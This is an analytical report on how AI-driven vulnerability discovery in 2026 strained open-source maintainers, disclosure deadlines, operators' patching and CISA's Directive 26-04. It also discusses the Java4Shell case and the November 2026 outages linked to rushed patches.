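The comparison somewhat overstates how well the companies do. The 2,100 patches came from an unstated number of customers, and Anthropic did not publish how many findings those customers left unfixed or how serious the patched ones were. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), but an "issue" can be much smaller than a vulnerability. Still, these organisations can repair flaws in bulk when they decide to, which most volunteer projects can't do.

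### What the reports ask of maintainers

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly to give them time to design patches. They were already dealing with a large number of poor AI-written reports from other people. Dismissing a bad report can take nearly as long as confirming a good one, because the maintainer has to understand the claim before rejecting it.

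Even a good model creates some of this work. Garrity notes that the one vulnerability Mythos found in curl came in a batch of five reports. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Because curl is so heavily audited, this batch is weak evidence of what a typical project would receive.

High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. At that pace, one volunteer handling them one at a time would need a year for 26 reports. In practice, people work on several at once, and part of the two weeks is probably waiting. But the average presumably leaves out unpatched flaws, which may well be harder to fix.

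Anthropic has promised not to send a project a large batch of findings without first trying to agree on a pace. This keeps maintainers from being overwhelmed, but the unsent findings wait at Anthropic while the flaws remain in the software. In October, however, the company launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends AI-written reports, without human review, to open-source projects that opt in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Projects with enough staff to handle the reports can get them sooner this way, while overworked projects can decline.

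Other efforts, like OpenAI's Patch the Planet, try to add people or reduce duplicated work. On 25 June about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites through the Linux Foundation. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), it gives critical open-source projects a shared security response team and a single disclosure process, so small projects do not have to deal with each finder's rules. The federal clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, has a similar aim for the most urgent flaws.

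Companies have trouble with this too. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on handling vulnerabilities, argues that finding flaws was never the hardest part and that most organisations have neglected the later steps for decades. She reports that when the video-call company Zoom was overwhelmed by reports in 2020, better procedures cut its caseload by 37% within weeks. Her company sells this kind of help, so the example is a favourable one, but it suggests that some of the delay comes from poor organisation rather than difficult code.

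### Patches written by AI

A model that can find a flaw can often suggest a repair, and Anthropic includes a candidate patch with its reports where it can. A good patch must remove the underlying mistake, so that an attacker cannot reach the same flaw by a slightly different path than the original exploit used. It must also not break anything that users rely on.

Some of these requirements are easier to test than others. Running the original exploit again takes minutes, and a project's automated tests can catch many broken features. Neither check rules out other paths to the flaw or shows that the patch works with all the other software that depends on the project. A success rate based only on those two checks will therefore be too high, and someone who knows the code still has to look for the remaining problems. Luta Security considers this the main reason the speed of patching still depends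 on people, even when an AI model has supplied the fix.

The largest published counts of AI-assisted repairs come from OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery* reports that between March and June 2026 the company's Codex Security tool processed changes to more than 30,000 code repositories. Human reviewers confirmed more than 70,000 fixes, and the tool resolved another 500,000 findings automatically. The 70,000 figure is impressive because people checked the fixes, although it doesn't show how many suggestions they rejected. The 500,000 figure is hard to interpret, since dismissing a false alarm might also count as resolving a finding.

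A simple calculation gives an idea of how much a suggested patch could help. If writing the patch takes up a share w of a maintainer's total work on a flaw, and AI reduces that part to nothing, the maintainer can handle

1 / (1 − w)

times as many flaws as before. Say a flaw takes ten hours, of which four go into writing the patch and six into confirming the report, reviewing, testing and releasing. With a perfect patch supplied, the maintainer needs six hours and gets through about 1.7 times as many flaws. To keep up with Anthropic's reports, maintainers would have to become more than six times as fast, which would require writing the patch to be about 85% of the work.

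That seems unlikely for most projects. AI would have to take over much of the confirmation and testing too, and maintainers would have to trust it. Projects with thorough automated tests are best placed to do this because they can reject a bad patch with little effort. Neglected projects with few tests are the worst placed, though they may need the most help.

### Why secrecy protects less than it did

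While a report is private, users depend on nobody else finding the same flaw. That was reasonable to expect when finding it took a skilled person weeks, but now many people can run similar models on the same code.

If m is the chance that someone else finds a flaw in a given month, and the months are independent, the chance that it stays undiscovered for k months is

(1 − m)ᵏ.

If the chance of someone else rediscovering a flaw is 5% a month, the flaw has about an 86% chance of staying secret for three months. If the chance is 30% a month, the flaw has a 70% chance of staying secret for one month and about a 34% chance for three. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has published a reliable rate of rediscovery.

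There is some direct evidence that the rate of rediscovery is rising. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no number. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. This small number probably undercounts rediscovery, because a criminal who finds the same flaw doesn't patch it. The contestants who withdrew from a hacking contest after OpenAI's Firefox finding probably had a similar experience.

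Secrecy also weakens after the patch comes out, since an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, argues that AI has shortened this work greatly. She thinks defenders can now reasonably, if imperfectly, assume no delay between a patch and the first exploit. Withholding the details for another month may then only give users a false sense of secrecy.

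### Shorter deadlines

Project Zero and Anthropic both shortened their deadlines in November 2026, three days apart. OpenAI's policy of September 2025 sets no fixed deadline.

| Finder | Previous limit | New limit | When full details follow a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | At the limit, whenever the patch came out |
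| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 30 days after the patch, previously 45 |
| OpenAI | None | None | Usually with the maintainer's consent |

Project Zero had made a smaller change in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would announce that it had done so, naming the product but giving no technical details (Willis, 2025). Willis was concerned about the upstream patch gap, the time between a supplier fixing a component and other companies building that fix into their products. A phone maker that knew a chip supplier had received a report could ask about it and prepare. Project Zero still makes these announcements.

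Until November, Project Zero gave users 30 days to install a patch before it published the details of a flaw. If a company released a patch on day 47, Project Zero published on day 77, and if the patch came on day 90, it published on day 120. Under the new rule, it publishes on day 90 in both cases. The first company's users now get 43 days to install the patch and the second company's users get none, so each day sooner that a company releases a patch gives its users another day to install it. With a fixed date, Project Zero also no longer has to argue with companies about whether a flaw counts as fixed, which had become difficult because the team now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year.

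The two organisations disagree about whether deadlines should depend on severity. Anthropic gives maintainers longer to fix less serious flaws, while Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity has no effect on how likely attackers are to find it. She is right about discovery, but Anthropic's rule makes more sense for a maintainer with 50 reports and time to fix ten, because that maintainer should fix the flaws that would do the most damage.

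Both policies make exceptions to their usual deadlines, including a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows delays where publication would cause very large-scale harm, but the team has granted only five in 12 years. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is more flexible. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic will negotiate a schedule for critical infrastructure and other software that is slow to update. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed.

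The companies that Project Zero consulted worried that an abrupt change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. They also feared that engineers would fix a flaw with a deadline before a more serious one without a deadline, and that companies with no hope of meeting the deadline would stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing the change in over more than a year. Anthropic's deadline for serious reports goes from 90 days to 30 in one step.

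Whether a shorter deadline helps depends mainly on how many maintainers can meet it. Suppose maintainers would fix 100 flaws on day 80 under the old limit. With a 30-day limit, they fix 80 of the flaws on day 28 but still need until day 80 for the other 20. The flaws then spend 5,160 fewer days in total secret and unfixed, but 20 of them are public without a fix for 50 days each, or 1,000 days in all. The change is worthwhile unless a day in public is more than about five times as dangerous as a day in secret. If maintainers can fix only 20 of the flaws by day 28, the total time in secret falls by 5,040 days, but the flaws spend 4,000 days in public without a fix. The change is then worthwhile only if a public day is less than about 1.3 times as dangerous as a secret one.

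An unpatched flaw is surely more dangerous once it is public, since every attacker can read the details. So a 30-day disclosure limit looks sensible for a company like Oracle or Apple and quite risky for a volunteer project that already has a backlog. As models improve and flaws stay secret for less time, this difference in danger will shrink, and the case for short limits will get stronger even for slow projects.

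Anthropic will soon have evidence on this point. Some of its reports of serious flaws are already past the old 90-day limit, and it has told the maintainers that it will publish them after another 30 days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already gone unfixed for more than three times the new deadline. If most of the maintainers release a fix in the final month, they needed more pressure; otherwise, they probably lacked the capacity.

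OpenAI deliberately left its disclosure timelines open in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) because it expected AI to find more complex flaws that would take more time and cooperation to repair. The repairs may still need that time and cooperation, but OpenAI can't keep a flaw private if someone else finds it too. When several organisations find the same flaw, the one with the shortest disclosure deadline effectively sets the disclosure date for all of them.

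### Java4Shell

On 17 November 2026, Oracle released a patch for a flaw in the Java programming language that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. The security firm Calif discovered the flaw and called it Java4Shell. Calif says about 90% of the 500 largest US companies use Java.

*CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif's researcher Quang Luong needed about an hour to find the flaw and two more to build the first working exploit. The AI use cost less than $200. Luong used OpenAI's Codex, and Calif may have had fewer restrictions than an ordinary customer because it also works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet. From the discovery until 17 November, users' only protection was that Calif and Oracle kept the flaw secret and nobody else was known to have found it.

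The later steps happened almost at once. Otto (2026), in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention*, reports that the maintainers' advisory, Oracle's patch and Calif's technical description all came out on the same day. CISA told organisations that evening to patch immediately. Oracle's November update covered 652 flaws across its products, so the warning also helped customers decide which to fix first. The severity scores would have helped less, because Oracle rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10 and Calif rated it 9.2.

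Calif published its description of the flaw at the same time as the patch, but held back the exploits for particular products until users had had time to upgrade. This compromise fits what Silvanovich says about patches. A skilled attacker could have worked out the flaw from the patch anyway, while the finished exploits would have helped less skilled attackers. The description also helped defenders. Fourteen hours after the disclosure, the security company CrowdSec released a rule for detecting attacks.

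*Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that by 19 November several security firms were seeing attempts to exploit the flaw, but nobody had confirmed a successful attack. On 30 November CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) still reported no mass exploitation. CrowdSec can see only the attacks that reach its own sensors and customers, and a careful attacker would try to avoid those. But the first two weeks were milder than the assumption of instant exploitation would suggest, probably because each product needs its own exploit.

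Many companies build Java into their own products, so repairs continued after Oracle released its patch. Two days later, Cisco, Red Hat and others were still working out which of their products were affected and preparing fixes. This delay is the upstream patch gap that Willis described, and customers could do little about the built-in copies of Java until the fixes arrived. Anyone who ran Java directly could install Oracle's patch at once, but it was one of four updates to the Java runtime in 29 days, according to Foojay's *What Java4Shell Teaches About Patching Java at AI Speed* (2026).

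## From a released fix to a protected system

Oracle released its Java patch on 17 November, but each affected server stayed vulnerable until its operator, the organisation that runs the software, installed the patch. Installation often takes longer than all the maintainer's work up to the release.

### What the operator has to do

Suppose a hospital runs an online booking system and the supplier releases a patch on a Tuesday. Someone at the hospital first has to notice it, which is hard when a single update can cover hundreds of flaws. The IT team then has to find every machine that runs the affected software, including the test server that a former employee set up and any products that contain the same component under another name. It tries the patch on a copy of the system to check that bookings still reach the patient records. If they do, the team agrees on a time when the system can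 go offline, perhaps the Sunday after next. It then installs the patch and confirms that it worked. Any machine that was switched off during the installation remains vulnerable.

Installing a patch may take only minutes. Most of the patch latency comes from waiting for people, test results and a period of low system use, so an AI model that writes patches faster does not shorten that wait.

### Why risk can rise on release day

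Because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch, a release increases the danger to machines that don't have the patch yet. Let a be the daily chance of an attack on an unpatched machine before the release, b the daily chance after it, and u the share of machines that are still unpatched. Across N machines, the expected number of attacks per day goes from Na to Nub. The total is therefore higher than it was before the release for as long as

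u > a / b.

If releasing a patch makes an attack on an unpatched machine three times as likely, total risk stays above its pre-release level until two thirds of machines have the patch. If it makes an attack ten times as likely, that threshold rises to nine tenths. Almost nobody has installed the patch on the first day, so total risk goes up at first. This isn't a good reason to withhold patches, since every machine would then stay exposed, but releasing them does shift the risk onto whoever patches last.

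Two flaws from 2025 fit this pattern. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, says that at least four groups of attackers had probably exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, before SAP released a patch in April. Six more did so afterwards. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch and three did afterwards. Some of the later groups may have learned of the flaws from news coverage or the earlier attacks rather than from the patches. Either way, an operator who installed the patches promptly would have been protected from most of the groups that Mandiant saw.

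### How long organisations take

The most widely quoted figures on patch latency come from the US telecoms company Verizon, whose 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report covers the year to October 2025. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of their KEV-listed vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

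It would be easy to conclude that organisations close half of these flaws within 43 days. But they fully fixed only 26% of them, so the median cannot cover the whole set. It almost certainly covers only the flaws that organisations eventually finished, which means that the share they had finished by day 43 was about

0.26 × 0.5 = 0.13.

The other 87% were still open. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because organisations found some of the flaws near the end of the year and had not yet had 43 days to fix them.

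A flaw also counts as open here until the organisation has patched every affected machine, even if it has patched 999 out of 1,000. The security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with data, counts each flaw on each machine separately, and by that measure the results look much better. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of these instances were still open 28 days after CISA added the flaw to the catalog, and that about 9% had no near-term prospect of a fix.

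The two sets of figures are compatible. If each machine had a 91% chance of eventually getting the patch, and an organisation had ten affected machines, the chance that all ten got it would be 0.91¹⁰, or about 39%. These chances are not independent, because one team usually patches many machines together, but an organisation that misses a few machines each time can still patch most of its machines while fully fixing few of its flaws. The per-flaw figure is more relevant to the hospital, because an intruder needs only one unpatched machine, but the per-machine figure is a better guide to how much damage an attack could do across the whole internet.

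Both Verizon and Qualys report a growing workload, and neither blames laziness. Verizon found that the median organisation had 16 KEV-listed flaws to deal with, up from 11 the year before. Qualys found that the median time from detecting an instance to closing it held steady at nine days, and that organisations closed more instances than in any earlier year. But the number of instances had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Part of that growth could come from Qualys scanning more machines, although this would not explain the increase in Verizon's count per organisation.

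All of this happened before Mythos Preview and the surge in AI-found flaws in 2026. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) says the same of the rise in attacks that begin with an exploit. These reached 31% of breaches and overtook stolen passwords for the first time. Operators were already falling behind when the number of new flaws was less than half what it is now.

Verizon suggests that organisations may have reached a limit on how fast they can patch. runZero's *Beyond bugs* (2026) quotes a passage saying that even the best organisations fix only 30% to 40% of KEV-listed instances in the first week, a ceiling Verizon compares to the speed of light. According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, lead author Alex Pinto told reporters that "patch faster" had stopped being a useful argument because it was impossible. Verizon measured a limit on processes in which people assess, approve and schedule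 each patch, so the comparison goes too far if it implies a law of nature. Software that updates itself avoids most of those steps.

### How soon attackers arrive

Mandiant calculates the mean time from the release of a patch to the first exploitation of the flaw. It was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means exploitation began, on average, before the patch was released.

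A few very early attacks can pull the mean down to −7 days even if attackers usually start after the patch. If attackers first exploit nine flaws ten days after each patch, and a spy agency has been using a tenth for 160 days before its patch, the mean is −7 days, although operators had ten days to patch nine of the ten. The figure also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited. The 50-day gap between Mandiant's −7 and Verizon's 43 doesn't measure how late organisations are, because Mandiant's figure is a mean across exploited flaws, counted from the patch, while Verizon's is a median across flaws that organisations finished fixing, counted from the day they detected them.

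The security company VulnCheck publishes the whole distribution, which is more useful. Its list of exploited flaws is broader than CISA's, and it measures the time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation. The table groups the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) for flaws that attackers were first known to exploit in each period.

| First known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
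|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

Operators could do little about most flaws in the first row, because attackers were already exploiting them when they became public. There are exceptions, because a patch sometimes comes out before its CVE, and Garrity (2026) warns in *State of Exploitation 2026* that not every flaw in this group was a zero-day. Speed matters most in the second row, where patching quickly can prevent a break-in. The last two rows contain 304 flaws, 61% of the total for 2026. An organisation that reliably installed every patch within a month of publication would have fixed nearly all of these before the first known attack. For such flaws, the 9% of machines that never get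 a patch are a bigger problem than a few days' delay in patching the rest.

Attackers seem to be speeding up. The second row has nearly as many flaws for six months of 2026 as for all of 2025, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports a much shorter median, which fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. Rapid7 counts the days until a flaw enters CISA's catalog, while VulnCheck's median includes flaws that were several years old when attackers began exploiting them. Both medians fell by roughly a third or more, but operators cannot tell from either one how long a newly published flaw is safe.

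So far, AI has added far more known flaws than attacks. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, published CVEs rose by 45% and newly exploited flaws by 10%. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities researchers had found with AI, Garrity could confirm that 14, or 1.3%, had been exploited, about the same rate as for flaws in general. However, exploitation is often discovered months or years later, and his data ends in June, before Britain's NCSC saw the increase in AI-assisted attacks that it reported in November.

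### CISA's Directive 26-04

If operators can't install every patch in time, they need a rule for what to install first. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued one in Binding Operational Directive 26-04, partly because AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. The directive applies to civilian agencies of the US government, and CISA (2026) recommends the same approach to everyone else.

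For each flaw on each machine, an agency answers four questions:

- Can strangers reach the machine over the internet without logging in?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to running the exploit?
- Does the exploit give partial or total control of the affected software?

The answers determine the deadline. This table condenses the sixteen combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

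| Exposed to the internet | In the KEV catalog | Automatable | Deadline if control is partial | Deadline if control is total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| Yes | No | No | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| No | Yes | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
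| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |

The deadline depends on where the machine is and not on the flaw's severity score, so an agency would not have to care whether Oracle or Calif had scored Java4Shell correctly. Suppose attackers can automate attacks on a flaw like Java4Shell, which can give them total control. The deadline is then three days for a public web server, even if nobody has exploited the flaw yet, and 60 days for an internal server. If CISA adds the flaw to its catalog, the deadline for the internal server drops to three days and the agency must also look for signs of a break-in, because a patch closes the way in without removing anyone who has already used it. After exploiting the SAP flaw, for instance, attackers installed hidden access that a later patch would have left in place.

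Three days is far faster than anything in Verizon's data, so the rule depends on few flaws getting that deadline. When CISA tested the rule at one large agency, only 1% of vulnerabilities had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. If those proportions held at an agency with 10,000 open vulnerabilities, it would have to fix 100 within three days and could leave 6,000 until the next upgrade.

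Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. One agency is a small sample, and CISA did not name it. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* adds that many agencies have little in-house security expertise and may struggle even to answer the four questions. CISA has offered to help them search for intruders.

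*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also objects that CISA gives no guidance on flaws that attackers exploit before the catalog lists them, or on flaws without a patch. The first gap is limited, since the directive sets a three-day deadline for an exposed flaw that attackers can automate and use to take full control, even if the catalog doesn't list it. The second is more serious, because a deadline for installing a patch doesn't help until the patch exists.

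Nobody knows yet how well agencies will meet the deadlines, which take effect only on 7 December 2026. Under the earlier directive on KEV-listed flaws, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The first useful figure will be the share of flaws with a three-day deadline that agencies fix on time. An improvement in the average across all flaws would be much less informative, since under this directive the average could get worse while agencies became safer.

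### Why the choice of patch can matter more than speed

To see how that could happen, let pᵢ be the daily chance that someone attacks through flaw i, and Lᵢ the number of days the flaw stays open. For small chances, the expected number of attacks is roughly

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ.

Suppose the hospital has a flaw on its public booking server with a 1% daily chance of attack, and another on an internal print server with a 0.01% chance. If it patches both after 20 days, the expected number of attacks is about 0.20. If it patches the booking server after three days and the print server after 60, it is about 0.04. The second schedule raises the average latency from 20 days to 31.5 but cuts the expected number of attacks by more than 80%.

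The gain is this large only because the two chances are far apart and the hospital knows which is which. The chances usually do differ this much for real flaws. New additions to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026 amounted to only 1.4% of the CVEs published then, so a team that patched in random order would spend nearly all its effort on flaws that attackers ignore. Knowing which flaws attackers will use is harder. Abbasi describes a minority of organisations that try to predict this and patch those flaws before CISA lists them. In 2025 Qualys's customers closed 63.7 million instances this way, 30% more than the year before, but the share of all instances closed this way fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

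Ranking flaws one at a time can also miss the danger of combining them. Alspach (2026), in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, quotes the founder of a security firm, who points out that AI can now link several lesser flaws into one attack. An intruder might use a flaw that gives partial control of the booking server, then move to the print server, which the hospital had reasonably left until later. Directive 26-04 sets the deadline for each flaw separately, so it can give a long deadline to every flaw in such an attack. This matters more as models improve, because Anthropic saw the most worrying progress in their ability to combine flaws.

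The objection is a good reason not to leave the 60% unpatched for years. It doesn't change which machines should be patched first, because most such chains have to start on a machine the attacker can reach. It is also a reason for operators to expose fewer machines. Taking the booking server's administration page off the internet is often quicker than patching it, and also lowers the risk from undiscovered flaws.

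### Automatic and manual updates

Much software now updates without the steps that delay the hospital. A browser such as Firefox downloads its updates in the background and installs them when the user restarts it. One restart gave users of Firefox 150 all 271 fixes from Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview, and nobody had to rank them. The provider of a cloud service such as web-based email patches its own servers, and customers may never hear about it.

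Suppliers can work this way because they control most of what could go wrong. Mozilla ships nearly the same program to everyone, and it can send an update to a small share of users first and stop if the program starts crashing. A hospital server may run a combination of programs and settings that exists nowhere else. Its supplier cannot test that combination, and if the server fails, patients cannot book appointments. So somebody at the hospital wants to approve each change, which takes time.

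The backlog is also in manually maintained systems. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that, for nearly every product type it compares, organisations had not fixed KEV-listed flaws on more than 50% of affected machines. The unfixed share was highest for development tools, followed by software for running virtual machines and tools for managing computers remotely. The last two are especially valuable to an attacker because one compromised server can give access to many others.

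Firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network have a similar problem. They run for long periods without a restart, and Mandiant notes that organisations often leave them out of vulnerability management. Many cannot run the usual security software, so the operator may not notice an intruder. These devices face the internet by design, which would put many of their flaws in the directive's classes with the shortest deadlines.

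The obvious remedy is to turn on automatic updates wherever a bad patch would do limited damage. That would suit most office laptops and many small websites. Content management systems, the software behind such websites, accounted for a third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026, most of them in add-ons for WordPress. A bakery loses little if an update breaks its website for a morning, and its owner is unlikely to read security notices. Automatic updates are riskier for a hospital's central systems, as the patch-related outages of November 2026 illustrate, because one update can break every machine at once.

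Automatic updates would also free staff to work on the systems that need their attention. If an IT team no longer had to approve updates for 2,000 laptops, it would have more time to test the patch for the booking system.

### When the fix is missing from the version people run

Even an operator who installs every update immediately can be vulnerable to a flaw that the maintainer has already fixed. Developers usually write a fix for the main branch, the copy of the code that will become the next version. Most users run a published release instead, and many stay on an older, still-supported release because upgrading could break something. Someone has to copy the fix into each of these releases, a step called backporting.

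Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the company Orca Security, has been scanning open-source projects for security fixes that were never backported to older versions. In an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he says he has found thousands, including serious flaws in popular projects. The number comes from his own automated scan and he gives no breakdown by severity, so it is uncertain how many of the gaps an attacker could use. But the mechanism is simple, and there is no obvious reason for such gaps to be rare.

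The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a security flaw, and the note attached to the change often referred to a security advisory. Backporting is manual work, because only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Small projects tend to spend their time on new features. Some had set up a label to start backports automatically, but never used it or never noticed that it didn't work.

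This is close to ideal for attackers, because the change is public and labelled as a security fix while the latest release still contains the flaw. The date F on which a fix comes out differs between versions, and some versions have no fix yet. For those versions, the exposure window would keep growing even if the operator's own latency were zero.

Bressers observes that such gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. This is as true for maintainers as for attackers, and maintainers have the advantage of knowing which versions they support, so they can check each security fix against all of them before publishing it. A project that accepts AI-written patches could have a model prepare the backports at the same time. Operators can do less, but they can ask suppliers which versions receive security fixes and avoid treating "fully updated" as proof that a known flaw is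 gone.

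## Systems that cannot be patched quickly or safely

Installing patches faster shortens the time attackers have to exploit a flaw, but a rushed patch can break the system it is meant to protect. In November 2026 several large American organisations had serious outages within a week, and many officials and experts blamed the hurry to fix flaws that AI had found. Other systems receive fixes years late or not at all.

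### The outages of November 2026

A Microsoft 365 outage began on 12 November 2026 and lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Most Exchange Online users could not reach their email. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company traced the failure to a July update for its gateway servers, which direct traffic to its online services. Under heavy load, a defect in the update made a server run out of processing power and memory. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they focused on weaker hardware, where the problem was milder.

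According to Microsoft's final report (2026), three ordinary conditions then coincided: some servers were out of service, Teams traffic had moved to the same gateway, and North American use was at its peak. Each server that failed passed its traffic to the next, and within two hours more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

The following afternoon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States for nearly five hours. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing transactions on 16 November, and by 17 November a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) was down. The table separates each organisation's own explanation from what other people said.

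| Organisation | Its own explanation | What others said |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A defect in a July update, exposed by heavy load | Some experts blamed the surge in patches for the outages in general |
| FAA | A flood of data from two sites, one of which was getting a new router | Sources told CBS News that a network update caused a crash |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting its own hardware | Senator Mark Warner's office blamed badly installed patches |
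| NSA | Scheduled routine maintenance | The director of national intelligence linked it to patching |

The NSA outage has the best evidence of a patching failure. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, publicly linked the outage to patches for PHP, software that runs many websites. His account fits the NSA statement, since patching is a kind of maintenance. It also fits the timing, as critical flaws in PHP had set off a worldwide scramble in October.

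The evidence about the banks is less direct. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a newspaper report in which three anonymous sources said Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes were responsible. JPMorgan's explanation doesn't rule this out, because a patch can introduce a bug or expose an old one. It is also unclear how many banks had outages. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also lists Bank of America and Wells Fargo, but Bank of America said it was operating normally. JPMorgan said other banks would have seen delays only on transactions involving its systems, according to *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions* (Free Press Journal).

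Rushed security patches don't explain the other two outages well. Microsoft's update had been running worldwide for more than three months. Microsoft may have written it in a hurry, since July was a record month for its security fixes at the time, but nobody was rushing to install it in November. At the FAA, a contractor was deploying a router on an old network, and Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the root cause was still under investigation.

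Clayton told Congress that the outages were separate and "associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). That description fits all four outages. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that patches for AI-found flaws caused the damage at the NSA, and some evidence for it at JPMorgan.

### How many patches there are

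Even if patching caused only some of these failures, operators have far more patching to do than a year ago. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from Qualys in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Its October update fixed about 1,400, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Across all suppliers, the 100,000 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November average about 315 a day.

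Attackers are known to have exploited only 1,363 of those 100,000, about the same share as in the first half of the year. Patching is still expensive. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

The flood may not last. Hendrix and Faler note that Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs in early November that it had peaked. A few days later, a security executive at Anthropic reportedly warned that the worst was still months away and would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Torvalds knows his own project best, but Linux has far more skilled maintainers than most software, so the flood could well peak there earlier than elsewhere.

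### How a correct fix can break a working system

A patch can fix a flaw and still cause an outage, because other software may depend on the behaviour that the patch changes. Suppose an attacker can take control of a hospital's booking server by sending it a badly formed message, and a patch makes the server reject such messages. If a 15-year-old laboratory machine sends its results in a slightly wrong format, the server will now reject those too.

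Installing a patch can also cause trouble, even when the patch itself works. A server that has run for two years may fail to restart because someone changed a setting in the meantime. When a team installs 50 patches in one night, the team may need hours to work out which one caused a failure.

If each patch has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something, the chance that at least one does is about 6% for 60 patches and about 70% for 1,200. These figures illustrate how a supplier's customers could have many more outages even if the quality of its patches stayed constant. They aren't a forecast, because no organisation runs everything Microsoft sells, and Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update that it tests as a whole.

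Less testing would also make each patch riskier. Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive quoted by The Straits Times, says emergency patches now reach core infrastructure within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". His company sells automated security tools, but Cliff Steinhauer of the nonprofit National Cybersecurity Alliance told Fortune much the same.

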